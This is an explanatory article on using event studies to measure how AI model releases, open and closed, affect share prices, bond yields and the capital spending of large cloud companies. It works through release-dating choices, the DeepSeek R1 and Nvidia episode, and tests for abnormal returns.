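# Event studies of AI model releases and AI investment

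## Model releases, AI capital spending and the causal question

An event study is a statistical method for measuring how the price of a security, such as a share or bond, responds to a particular piece of news. The researcher identifies the date of the news, estimates how the price would have moved that day without it, and attributes the difference between the actual and estimated movements to the news. Economists have used the method for decades to study mergers, profit announcements and changes in the law. Some now apply it to AI model releases, because a few have coincided with very large movements in technology companies' share prices.

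Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) will probably spend around $800 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and the servers and chips inside them, up from about $155 billion in 2022. New models came out throughout those years, but it is hard to show that they caused the spending, because a company that expected demand for AI to grow would have built data centres whether or not a given model appeared in a given week. The causal question is therefore how much more or less companies spend because a particular model came out, and whether the effect depends on the developer giving the model away.

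### Who releases models and who pays for data centres

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called parameters or weights. Its release is when the developer first lets outsiders use it. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file and sells access to it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), developers usually charge either by the amount of text processed, for companies that connect their own software to the model, or by monthly subscription. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the file, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run it. People often loosely call these models open source, though the training data and much of the code usually stay private. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude are closed, while the Chinese company DeepSeek is known for open weights. Google releases both kinds, the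 closed Gemini models and the open-weight Gemma models.

The companies that release models are often not the ones that buy the chips. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy divide the industry into hardware vendors such as Nvidia, cloud providers that own data centres and rent out computing capacity, and AI labs that train models and sell their use. Google belongs to more than one group. OpenAI and Anthropic own no large data centres and rent most of their computing capacity. Contracts and shareholdings tie them to their cloud providers. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and Amazon and Google both hold stakes in Anthropic.

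This arrangement is awkward for an event study. Both labs were privately held when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote in January 2026, so OpenAI had no share price that could react to a model release. Researchers had to study the share prices of Microsoft, Nvidia or a wider group of firms instead, and explain why the news should affect them.

Hyperscalers are the cloud providers with the largest data-centre fleets, but there is no official list of them. Carpinelli and colleagues apply the term to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together hold 65% of the world cloud market, and call Meta a "quasi-hyperscaler" because its data centres mainly run its own apps. Other writers include both Meta and Oracle. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that these five firms owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. According to S&P Global's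 *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), they accounted for 13% of all capital spending by companies in the S&P 500 share index in 2020 and 30% in 2025, and the analysts surveyed expect 52% by 2028.

### Capital expenditure from 2022 to 2026

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. American listed companies report it every quarter in filings to the securities regulator. On the same day, or on the call with analysts that follows, most of the hyperscalers also give guidance, a forecast of their capex for the year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) has the most complete recent set of figures, all taken from company filings except Microsoft's 2026 forecast. The table below gives these figures in billions of dollars. Its last column replaces the paper's 2026 forecasts with the guidance in force at the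 end of October 2026, as collected in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Oracle, which keeps the earlier figure.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (June forecast) | 2026 (October guidance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
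| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 65 |
| Total | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 785–805 |

The jump from 2025 to 2026 in this table is too large because the figures up to 2025 follow the companies' accounting years, which end in June for Microsoft and May for Oracle, while the 2026 figures are for the calendar year. Microsoft's $65 billion for "2025" covers July 2024 to June 2025. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, by Fitzgerald, puts Microsoft's spending at $118 billion for calendar 2025, including $29 billion of finance leases, which are long leases that work much like buying equipment on credit. On that basis, the four companies other than Oracle spent $251 billion in 2024 and $416 billion in 2025. Their guidance for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, which would be growth of about three quarters, compared with a doubling in the table.

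Published totals for capital spending differ widely. For 2025 alone, Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives $359 billion for four firms, on Bloomberg's count, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* gives nearly $500 billion for five. Oracle, the fifth firm, explains only a small part of the gap. Accounting rules don't define capex, and companies treat finance leases differently. According to Epoch AI's notes on method, Microsoft counts new finance leases when it talks to investors, Meta counts only the repayments on them, and Alphabet and Oracle count neither. Epoch AI used company filings to calculate the sum of cash purchases and new finance leases for all five firms. Comparisons over time have to use one definition throughout, because changing it can move the total by more than any single model plausibly could.

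None of the totals isolates AI spending either. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery trucks, and its $220 billion plan for 2026 also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Amazon's cloud division made up 72% of the company's capex in 2025. The other companies publish no comparable split, and none of them says how much of its cloud spending is for AI.

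Companies revise their capital spending guidance at most four times a year. In January 2026 the four largest spenders expected to spend a little over $640 billion for the year. The range rose to $720–745 billion by July and slipped to $720–740 billion in October. Meta raised its range by $10 billion in April and, in the release that Wachter and Wachter cite, attributed this mainly to higher component prices. Microsoft's figure fell by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, its finance chief Amy Hood told analysts on a call described in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Neither company mentioned a model in its explanation. Because labs release many models between one quarterly report and the next, a revision in guidance cannot by itself be attributed to any one of them.

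### What an event study measures

Share prices change by the second, which is the main reason for turning to them. Suppose a lab releases a model on a Tuesday, and a cloud company's shares fall 5% that day. The fall alone says little, because the whole market may have been falling. So the researcher takes an earlier stretch of ordinary trading days, perhaps half a year, and works out how the company's shares usually move with the market. If they typically move by 1.5% for every 1% in the market, and the market fell by 1% on that Tuesday, a fall of 1.5% was to be expected. The remaining 3.5% is the abnormal return:

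abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the company's usual sensitivity to the market (1.5 in the example) and α is its average daily drift, which is normally close to zero. The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event. If 3.5% is much more than the shares usually deviate from their expected return on a quiet day, the researcher has evidence that something specific to the company, or to its industry, happened.

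Attributing an abnormal price move to a model release depends on the efficient-market premise that prices absorb public news quickly. A window of a day or two is enough if investors take hours to work out what a model means, but if they took months, the effect would be spread over that time and lost among other events. The premise also explains why one day's price change can reflect new expectations about many years of profits. A company's market value is roughly the present value of all the profits investors expect it to make, so a 3.5% abnormal fall in a company worth $3 trillion means that investors have lowered their valuation of those profits by about $105 billion.

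That $105 billion is a change in the company's market value, not in its planned spending, so it isn't comparable with the figures in the capex table. An event study also measures only the effect of unexpected news. If traders already expected the model, most of its effect was in the price before the release.

### From a release to a data centre

To alter AI capital spending, a model release must first change what people believe about how capable AI will be, what it will cost to run, or who will sell it. Those beliefs must then change asset prices. Either the prices or the beliefs themselves must lead managers to change their spending plans, and those plans must turn into spending. An event study measures only the step from beliefs to prices, and it measures that step incompletely because researchers can observe the prices but not the beliefs.

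At the first link, the people who decide on spending may learn nothing new on the release date. Google's executives presumably know what Gemini can do well before the public does, and Microsoft's long partnership with OpenAI gave it an early view of some of that lab's work. These companies could change their spending plans months before a release, while investors find out on the day. In that case, the release does move the stock price and spending does rise, but the decision to spend came before the release.

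The link from beliefs to plans is easiest to see in a formula. Wachter and Wachter build a model in which the AI sector is subject to rare productivity booms, and a firm in that sector wants a capital stock of

K* = z × [αΩ / (r + δ)]^(1/(1−α)), where Ω = (1 − p) + p × e^((1−α)ξ)

In this formula, z is current productivity, α is capital's share of income (not the α of the event study), r is the return investors require, δ is the rate at which equipment wears out, p is the probability of a boom in the next period, and ξ is the log size of the boom. Wachter and Wachter estimate from the surge in investment that one boom multiplies productivity by about 2.7. With that figure and an illustrative capital share of one third, a release that raised the probability of a boom in the coming year from 10% to 20% would raise the desired capital stock by about 13%.

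The firm's share price does not appear in the formula. Beliefs about AI affect the spending plan directly, through z and p, while financial markets affect it only through r. If a release made investors more nervous and raised the required return from 10% to 11%, with equipment wearing out at 20% a year, the desired capital stock would fall by about 5%. In a model like this, a change in the share price on release day mostly reflects the same change in beliefs that changes the plan. It can still be useful evidence about the plan, but only if the two move together in a known way, and often they need not.

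If an open-weight model matched the best closed ones and cost a tenth as much to run, investors in a cloud company might expect the company to need fewer chips to serve its customers, which would raise its share price and lower its capex. They might instead expect cheap AI to attract so many new customers that both would rise. Or they might think the company had lost its lead and would have to spend heavily to regain it, which would lower its share price and raise its capex. The direction of the price movement does not settle which of these they believed.

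Share prices can also stay flat even when spending changes a great deal. A company that borrows $10 billion and builds a data centre worth exactly $10 billion raises its capex without changing its value to shareholders. Wachter and Wachter make a similar assumption, that the last dollar of AI investment just breaks even. A flat share price on release day is therefore weak evidence that the release did not affect investment.

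The last link, from plans to spending, is slow. Google treated ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022 as an emergency, yet according to Platformonomics it took more than a year to build infrastructure materially faster. Meta and Amazon's cloud division cut their capex in the first year, while Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its own by 45% in 2023. The five-firm total in the table fell slightly that year. Companies also settle some of each quarter's spending long in advance. Alphabet's commitments to future purchases stood at $924 billion at the end of September 2026, against $51 billion of capex in that quarter, so a release in September could have had very little effect on the quarter's spending, whatever it did to Alphabet's plans.

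These delays are one reason to be wary of comparisons that start from a famous release. Epoch AI's title correctly states that capex has quadrupled since GPT-4, but the same would be true from any other date in the spring of 2023. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the release caused the increase.

### Five claims and what each would require

"Model releases affect AI investment" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one may not bear on the others. Each is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so the alternative needs to be specified.

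The simplest counterfactual is that the lab never released the model. This is a sensible comparison over two days of trading but not over two years, since several labs work on similar systems and another would probably have released something comparable before long. For spending, the better comparison is usually with a later release, and part of the effect is then a change in timing, such as a data centre being built in 2026 instead of 2027. For claims about openness, the right comparison is with the same model released closed. Comparing DeepSeek's open releases with OpenAI's closed ones does not isolate the effect of openness, because the two labs also differ in country, prices, access to chips and how much investors expected of them.

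| Claim | What would have happened otherwise | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The release moved one firm's price | The same days with no release | An abnormal return well outside the firm's usual daily noise, with no other major news in the window |
| It moved exposed firms relative to others | The same days with no release, both groups moving in their usual relation | A measure of exposure to AI fixed before the release, and returns that line up with it |
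| It changed expected capex | The forecasts and guidance that would have been issued with no release, or a later one | Forecasts dated just before and just after, and a way to set aside changes in component prices and late deliveries |
| It changed actual capex | Spending over the following quarters or years if the model had come later | Several quarters of spending on one definition, a credible comparison group, and allowance for delays and earlier commitments |
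| Open releases do this differently from closed ones | The same model, on the same day, released closed | Many releases of both kinds, matched on capability, price and surprise |

An ordinary event study can support the first claim, and with a good measure of exposure it can support the second. The other three need evidence from outside the stock market, and the findings can conflict for the same release. Days after DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one session, yet the biggest buyers of its chips later forecast higher spending for the year, as The Irish Times' *Big Tech lines up over $300bn in AI spending for 2025* (2025) reported.

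### Relative and aggregate effects

The second claim needs particular care because comparing exposed firms with others, the standard way to remove news that affects every firm, also removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. Suppose two cloud companies, A and B, each plan to spend $100 billion. A hosts a lab that releases a new model. B has no connection to the lab, so the researcher uses it as the comparison. The table shows three possible outcomes for these plans, in billions of dollars.

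| What happens after the release | A's plan | B's plan | Change in A minus change in B | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers move from B to A | 110 | 90 | +20 | 0 |
| New customers go to A, and B is unaffected | 120 | 100 | +20 | +20 |
| Demand for AI rises everywhere, most of all at A | 130 | 110 | +20 | +40 |

The comparison gives $20 billion in every row, although total investment is unchanged in the first and up by $40 billion in the last. With two firms, the change in the total always equals the measured difference plus twice the change at B, and the method assumes that the change at B is zero. The same arithmetic applies to share prices. If A gains 4% and B, a company of equal size, loses 4%, an event study finds a relative effect of 8 percentage points, although the two companies' combined value is unchanged.

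The first row is plausible. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Hood said of Microsoft in October 2026, and where chips and electricity are the limit, a successful model may change who gets the next batch of chips without changing how many the factories make. Axios raises a similar possibility for the whole economy, that AI projects push up borrowing costs and use land and other resources that would have gone into, say, a warehouse. Rivalry has the opposite effect. If A's expansion frightens B into building more too, the comparison understates the total increase.

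Capital spending can also move outside the sample. When a hyperscaler rents capacity from a smaller data-centre company such as CoreWeave, the capex appears in CoreWeave's accounts and the hyperscaler records only a running cost. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the capex of four such companies and Elon Musk's xAI was about $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, which the five-firm total excludes. If a release shifted $10 billion of data-centre construction from Microsoft to CoreWeave, hyperscaler investment would appear to fall even though the same data centres were built.

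Closed and open-weight model releases probably differ in how widely their effects on investment spread across firms. A closed model earns money for its developer and the cloud company that hosts it, so its effect should be concentrated in a few firms, and a study can detect it by comparing them with other firms. An open-weight model can run on anyone's servers. If it raises demand for computing, it may do so for both groups of firms, and the comparison will subtract most of the effect. A study could therefore find large relative effects for closed releases and small ones for open releases even if both had the same effect on total investment.

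## Choosing, dating and classifying the releases

Before looking up any prices, a researcher has to decide which releases count, what day each one happened, and which to call open. These decisions can determine the result. Labs put out so many new models, updates and previews that someone who picks the important ones after seeing how the market reacted can find an effect where there is none. Four recent studies of markets and AI releases differ in these choices, and their lists of releases differ more than one might expect for public events.

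### Which releases count

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bond yields, and others have used their list of release dates as a starting point. The July 2026 version has 30 dates, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose the labs first, using Arena (formerly LMArena), a website that ranks models by having people vote between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. Four labs were most consistently near the top of the ranking: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For each lab, they took the major updates to its flagship series, such as GPT or Claude, and used the release date from the lab's own website where possible.

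All the flagship models on this list are closed, so a study that uses it can measure only the effect of closed releases. Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagships had open weights, were added only as a check, which gave similar results.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, set out to fill that gap with 47 releases up to August 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The list builds on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's and adds Google's and OpenAI's open-weight models and the major releases of Meta, the Chinese company Alibaba and the French lab Mistral. It covers the labs that made the 50 highest-ranked models on Arena on 4 August 2025, except those that mostly adapt other labs' open models and four Chinese labs (Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Tencent) whose releases for English-speaking users Björkegren considered more minor.

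A ranking from August 2025 is a questionable guide to what mattered in 2023. It favours labs that were still doing well two years later and would omit a lab that impressed investors for a few months and then fell behind. Andrews and Farboodi have a milder version of this problem because they judged consistency over the whole period.

*AI Premium* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026), a study of share prices, sorts releases by developer. Its "frontier" group contains 29 releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its second group contains 36 releases by all other developers. The second group includes xAI, one of Andrews and Farboodi's four leading labs, along with an image generator and several models for business customers. Both groups mix open and closed models (eight of the 29 frontier releases have open weights), so comparing the two groups does not compare open with closed.

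The fourth list comes from a study of the natural rate of interest, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, reused Andrews and Farboodi's dates up to September 2025, with one correction. They also gave the fullest argument for starting with ChatGPT. Before its release, labs mostly announced progress in technical papers, and products often followed 12 to 18 months later, with waiting lists. Few people outside the field noticed when Google presented its LaMDA model in May 2021 or published a paper on the much larger PaLM in April 2022. American searches for "artificial intelligence" stayed low until ChatGPT and then climbed quickly.

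| List | Period | Releases | Which labs | Open-weight releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrews and Farboodi | Nov 2022 – Dec 2025 | 30 dates | Four labs most consistently near the top of Arena | None |
| Björkegren | Nov 2022 – Aug 2025 | 47 | Makers of Arena's top 50 models in August 2025, with exceptions | 23 |
| Borri and colleagues, frontier | Apr 2024 – Mar 2026 | 29 | Five named labs | 8 |
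| Borri and colleagues, other | Mar 2024 – Feb 2026 | 36 | Any other lab, flagship or series-defining models only | Many |
| Christensen and Rudebusch | Nov 2022 – Sep 2025 | 26 dates | As Andrews and Farboodi | None |

Even once the labs are chosen, deciding which releases are "major" takes judgement. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and o3 two days later. Of these two, Andrews and Farboodi list only GPT-4.1, Björkegren lists only o3, and Borri and colleagues list both. Andrews and Farboodi include Claude Opus 4.1, an incremental update, but not Claude Opus 4.5, which Borri and colleagues list as Anthropic's flagship. Lists also change between drafts. An earlier version of *AI Premium* had 19 frontier releases and 28 others. The estimated effect of frontier releases on share prices was somewhat smaller in the later version, though other details of the calculation had also changed.

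### Which day a release happened

One model can have several dates: the announcement, the first access for selected testers, the opening to the public, the publication of the weights, and sometimes a leak. Andrews and Farboodi use the lab's release date, Björkegren the announcement, and Christensen and Rudebusch the first day of broad public availability. For xAI's Grok 1.5, Björkegren uses 28 March 2024 and the other two papers use 15 May, 48 days later.

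Researchers do not always follow their own rule. All three of these lists date Google's chatbot Bard to 6 February 2023, when Google announced it and gave it to trusted testers. The public could not sign up until 21 March, so the February date is six weeks early under a rule of broad public availability.

Meta's first Llama model is even harder to classify. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers and officials whose applications it approved. Someone leaked the weights on 3 March, after which anyone could get a copy, and Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down. Björkegren counts the model as an open release on 24 February. By the usual definition of open weights, it was not open until the leak. The first Llama that Meta itself offered for open download was Llama 2, on 18 July.

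Smaller discrepancies come from web pages. Anthropic's post about Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 21 June 2024, the date Borri and colleagues use, but the company's identifier for the model contains 20 June, and Google's cloud service announced the model that day. xAI presented Grok 3 in a livestream on 17 February 2025 but dated its post 19 February. A day or two matters a great deal for the shortest share-price window in *AI Premium*, which covers only the event day and the day after, but hardly matters for a bond study that follows yields for 15 trading days on each side of a release.

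Weekend releases raise a similar problem. Meta released Llama 4 on Saturday 5 April 2025. Björkegren assigns each release to the last business day on or before it, which makes Friday 4 April the event day. The S&P 500 fell about 6% that Friday over American tariffs, and trading ended before anyone could download the model. Borri and colleagues move weekend releases to the next trading day. This rule is better because prices cannot respond to a release before it happens unless the news gets out early. Christensen and Rudebusch use the closest trading day in either direction.

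### Gemini 2.0 Flash

Andrews and Farboodi date the release of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 30 January 2025, citing the release notes of the Gemini app. Christensen and Rudebusch corrected this to 11 December 2024, citing Google's changelog for developers, and Björkegren and Borri and colleagues also date it to December. Google let people use an experimental version in December and made the model standard in the app in January. Anyone interested could have tried the model in December, so most of what investors had to learn was available then.

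The two dates are more than 30 trading days apart. With a window of 15 trading days on each side, the two windows share no price data, because the December window closes on 3 January, before the January window opens. The January window also contains the fall in technology shares of 27 January, which had nothing to do with Gemini. Using the December date instead of the January one changes the yearly counts from seven releases in 2024 and sixteen in 2025 to eight and fifteen. This affects the statistical test, because Andrews and Farboodi compare their result with random dates, drawing as many from each year as there were releases.

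One wrong date among 30 releases will not usually change the conclusion drawn from the average. A wrong date matters more in a study of a single company or release, where there is nothing to average it with.

### DeepSeek R1 and the day the market moved

DeepSeek released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025, a public holiday on which American exchanges were closed. Technology shares fell a week later, on Monday 27 January, when Nvidia dropped 17%. An event study of the release has to choose which of the two dates to treat as the event.

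Borri and colleagues list both the release and the later market fall in their calendar, labelling the fall "market recognition", but they use only the release date in their calculations. Because 20 January was a market holiday, their event day becomes 21 January, four trading days before the fall. Only the longest of their three windows, which runs to the fifth trading day after the release, includes the fall. Björkegren also uses 20 January, and cites the later fall as an example of how long a market can take to understand a release.

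The temptation to use 27 January is easy to understand, because a short window around 20 January misses the most famous market reaction to any AI model. The trouble is that the only reason to choose 27 January is that prices fell on it. Suppose a release has no effect at all on a company whose shares typically deviate from their expected return by 2% a day. If the researcher always measures the release day, the average effect over many such releases will be zero, as it should be. If the researcher instead looks through the first five trading days and calls the worst one the event, the average "effect" will be a fall of about 2.3%. The chance that at least one of the five days looks unusual at the conventional 5% level is about 23%. (Both figures assume that the daily deviations are independent and follow a normal distribution.)

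Chance variation of 2% a day does not produce a 17% fall, and R1 is the most plausible cause. But dating R1 by its worst day creates a bias when a study averages R1 with other releases. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, came out on 26 December 2024, and no one has looked for the day the market recognised it. If a study uses the worst day for R1 but the release day for V3 and the rest, the average overstates the effect of open releases. Any comparison of open with closed releases has the same bias, because the release dated differently is an open one.

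If researchers think share prices take a week to reflect a release, they should use a one-week window for every release and accept the extra noise. They could instead date releases by a marker of public attention that does not depend on share prices, such as the first day a model's app tops the download charts. DeepSeek's app did so around the weekend before the fall in share prices. The marker would have to apply to every release and come before the price movement, since a crash also leads people to download the app.

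### What else differs between open and closed releases

Open models tend to be further behind the best model available at their release than closed models are. They are also more often Chinese. Nine of Björkegren's 23 open releases come from Alibaba or DeepSeek, while none of the 24 closed releases comes from a Chinese lab. Two papers that Björkegren cites found that open models cost 70–90% less to use than closed models of similar quality.

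Björkegren tested whether some of these differences, rather than the licence, could explain the study's main finding that long-term bond yields fell around closed releases and rose around open ones. The study divided the releases by Arena rating (above or below the median), by how far the model was behind the best one at its release, and by whether users of the forecasting site Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later around the release. It also compared open models from Chinese labs with those from other labs. None of these divisions consistently explained the movements in 30-year government bond yields, and the licence gave the largest and statistically strongest difference.

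This is useful evidence against the simplest alternative, that "open" is only a proxy for "worse" or "Chinese", but it is weaker than it looks. The test examines one characteristic at a time and does not compare open and closed models with the same rating. The comparison by country sets nine releases against fourteen, so it could have detected only a large difference. The list has no Chinese closed releases, so the test cannot show whether a Chinese closed model affects yields as an American one does. The ratings come from a single snapshot in August 2025, and Björkegren accepts that they may be a poor measure of a model's economic importance. Björkegren also did not divide the releases by price, which may be the most important difference for investment.

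A better comparison would use open and closed releases from the same lab. Google and OpenAI account for five of the 23 open releases: four versions of Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss. But the Gemma models are much smaller than Google's closed Gemini models, and investors had no reason to treat them as equivalent. Grok 1 comes closest to being the same model released both ways. xAI offered it as a closed model in November 2023 but didn't publish its weights until the following March, when most of what investors could learn about its abilities was already known.

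### Crowded months

Andrews and Farboodi use one release date from 2022, six from 2023, seven from 2024 and sixteen from 2025. A window of 15 trading days on each side covers 31 days, so the sixteen windows for 2025 total 496 days in a year with about 250 trading days. The average trading day in 2025 therefore fell within about two release windows, or about four if the windows extend 30 days on each side. Researchers can use regressions to divide the movement among overlapping windows, but these require additional assumptions, and few days outside the windows remain for comparison.

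The worst crowding was in early August 2025, when three notable models appeared within three days.

| Date | Release | Weights | Andrews and Farboodi | Björkegren | Borri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August | OpenAI gpt-oss | Open | No | Yes | No |
| 5 August | Anthropic Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | Yes | No | No |
| 7 August | OpenAI GPT-5 | Closed | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Andrews and Farboodi treat 5 August as the date of a closed release and Björkegren treats it as the date of an open one, though the price data are the same. Even a window of one day on each side does not separate the 5 August releases from GPT-5, released on 7 August, because 6 August falls in both windows. No statistical method can recover the separate effects of two models released on the same day from one bond yield. The relative movements of different companies' shares might help separate them, if it were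 clear in advance which companies each model should benefit.

Labs may also deliberately release models close together, rushing one out when a competitor announces its own. Andrews and Farboodi identify this as a weakness of treating release dates as random within a year.

### Fixing the list in advance

Most of these problems have simple remedies, provided the researcher adopts them before looking at prices:

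1. Admit labs by their standing at the time. If a lab had a model in Arena's top ten in the month before a release, the release counts. Newcomers need another way in, such as a rating close to the best model's within a week of release.
2. Decide what "major" means from version numbers. Either every numbered update to a flagship series counts or only the whole-number ones do.
3. Record every date for each model, with the hour. The main date should be the first on which any member of the public could use a closed model or download an open one. The other dates can serve as a check.
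4. Move releases that come after the market closes, at weekends or on holidays to the next trading day.
5. Treat releases that fall within a few days of each other as one event, and leave any event that mixes open and closed models out of the comparison between them.
6. Write down each model's licence, price, size, country and distance from the best rival as they stood on release day.
7. Compile the list from the labs' changelogs and not from news coverage, because journalists write more about the releases that moved markets. Keep the releases that nobody noticed.

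For past releases, researchers are writing these rules after seeing the market reactions. They know how Nvidia's shares moved on 27 January 2025, and it is hard to write a rule for including DeepSeek without thinking of that. They can reduce this bias by publishing results for several reasonable lists of releases side by side, and by applying a rule written today to releases over the next few years.

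## Measuring the abnormal price movement and its uncertainty

After identifying the release and its date, a researcher has to work out how much of the price movement was abnormal and how often a movement that large occurs on days without a release. The first task takes a few lines of arithmetic, but the second is harder and published studies often get it wrong.

### The market model

The event window is the day or days over which the researcher measures the effect. The estimation window is the earlier period used for comparison, often 100 to 250 trading days. Many studies leave a gap of about a month between the two, so that leaks about the event do not count as normal behaviour. To find α and β, the researcher fits a straight line to the daily returns of the company, R, and the market, M, in the estimation window:

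Rₜ = α + β × Mₜ + εₜ

Here ε is the part of the day's return that the market does not explain. In the event window, the same remainder, calculated with the fitted α and β, is the abnormal return, and its sum over the window's m days is the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. To judge the size of the CAR, the researcher needs to know how large abnormal returns usually are. That figure is the residual volatility s, calculated from the n days of the estimation window:

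s² = (sum of squared abnormal returns in the estimation window) / (n − 2)

Subtracting 2 allows for having estimated α and β from the same days. If abnormal returns on different days are independent, their variances add up, so the standard error of the CAR is s × √m and the test statistic is

t = CAR / (s × √m)

If the release had no effect and abnormal returns followed a normal distribution, t would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time, so by convention a t in that range is significant at the 5% level. This formula ignores the uncertainty from estimating α and β, but Nguyen and Wolf (2023), in *Single-firm inference in event studies via the permutation test*, consider that uncertainty negligible when n minus the number of estimated parameters is above 100.

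For AI companies, an estimation window of 200 days will contain many other model releases. If those releases moved the shares, they raise s, so a new release has to cause a larger movement to stand out.

### Nvidia on 27 January 2025

Nvidia's 17% fall that day reduced its market value by $589 billion, according to a press report that Björkegren cites, so the company had been worth about $3.5 trillion. The other inputs are round numbers for illustration: the S&P 500 falls 1.5%, Nvidia's α is zero and its β is 2, its residual volatility is 2.5% a day, and it makes up 6.5% of the index.

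With a β of 2, a 1.5% fall in the market gives an expected return of −3%. The abnormal return is −17% − (−3%) = −14%, and dividing it by the standard error of 2.5% gives a t-statistic of −5.6. About $485 billion of the loss was abnormal.

This calculation understates the abnormal loss because Nvidia was itself in the index. A 17% fall in a company with a 6.5% weight takes 1.1 percentage points off the index, which is most of the 1.5% fall that the calculation blamed on the market. The return on the rest of the index was only

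(−1.5% + 0.065 × 17%) / (1 − 0.065) ≈ −0.4%

The β also needs correcting because Nvidia was in the index throughout the estimation window, so some of its apparent sensitivity to the market reflected its own price movements. If the index usually moves by 0.8% a day, the illustrative figures imply a β of about 1.3 against the rest of the index and a residual volatility of 2.8%.

| | Whole index as benchmark | Index without Nvidia |
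|---|---|---|
| Benchmark return | −1.5% | −0.4% |
| β | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Expected return | −3.0% | −0.5% |
| Abnormal return | −14.0% | −16.5% |
| Residual volatility | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| t | −5.6 | −5.9 |
| Abnormal loss of value | $485 billion | $570 billion |

Nvidia's share price reaction is clear without the correction. The correction matters more for the companies that buy the chips, whose shares moved much less. Microsoft was down 3% late that morning, according to a market note from Briefing.com, *NVIDIA and other AI-related stocks suffering heavy losses today on DeepSeek R1* (2025). If it had closed there, with a β of 1 against either benchmark and a residual volatility of 1.2%, its abnormal return would have been −1.5% (t about −1.3) against the whole index and −2.6% (t about −2.2) against the index without Nvidia. Only the second is significant at the 5% level, so a researcher's conclusion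 about Microsoft could depend on whether the benchmark includes Nvidia.

Removing Nvidia from the benchmark is not enough, because the same news affected other companies in the index. When Briefing.com wrote its note, the chipmaker Broadcom was down 15%, and Constellation Energy and Vistra, two electricity companies that investors associated with data centres, were down 19% and 26%. *Stock Market Responses to Economy-Wide Events*, a guide from the software provider EventStudyTools, recommends using a benchmark that the event did not affect, such as an index covering other countries. But foreign indexes also contain chipmakers. For AI news, it is probably better to build a benchmark from American companies with little connection to AI, chosen before the event. The abnormal return then includes the release's effect on AI shares as a group, along with the effect of any other news that moved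 them that day.

### One company on one day

If returns were normally distributed, the chance of a fall this large on an ordinary day, with a t of −5.9, would be about one in 500 million. That figure is not credible, because share prices have far more extreme days than a normal distribution allows. These extreme days matter little in a study of hundreds of companies with separate event dates, because the average of many independent returns is close to normal even if the returns themselves are not, but a study of one company on one day has only a single return.

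Nguyen and Wolf calculate how often the usual test finds an effect when there is none, assuming that returns follow a distribution with much fatter tails than the normal (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). At the 1% level the test does so 2.1% of the time, about twice as often as it should. At the 10% level it does so only 6.6% of the time, which makes it more likely to miss real effects.

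Gelbach, Helland and Klick (2013), in *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies*, tested the standard approach on a broad set of American shares from 2000 to 2007 and found that it performed poorly on both counts. Their alternative, the sample-quantile test, does not assume that abnormal returns are normally distributed. The researcher ranks the abnormal returns from the estimation window from worst to best and checks where the event day's return would rank among them. With 199 earlier days, a fall is significant at the 5% level if the event day is among the ten worst of the 200, and at the 1% level if among the two worst.

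Nvidia's shares fell further on 27 January than on any of the previous 199 trading days, so the event day ranks first of 200, which gives a p-value of 0.005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the event had no effect.) The true probability may well be smaller, but a ranking of 200 days cannot give a p-value below 0.005. This p-value also doesn't account for the choice of 27 January, which was the worst of the first five trading days after R1 came out. The chance that the worst of five ordinary days would be lower than all 199 earlier ones is about 0.025, which is still small but far larger than one in 500 million.

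The sample-quantile test works for a single day, and Nguyen and Wolf's permutation test extends the idea to event windows of several days. The researcher pools the abnormal returns from both windows, shuffles them at least 10,000 times, and recalculates t after each shuffle as if the last m returns were the event window. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a t at least as extreme as the original. It is exact in samples of any size if abnormal returns are independent and come from the same distribution throughout.

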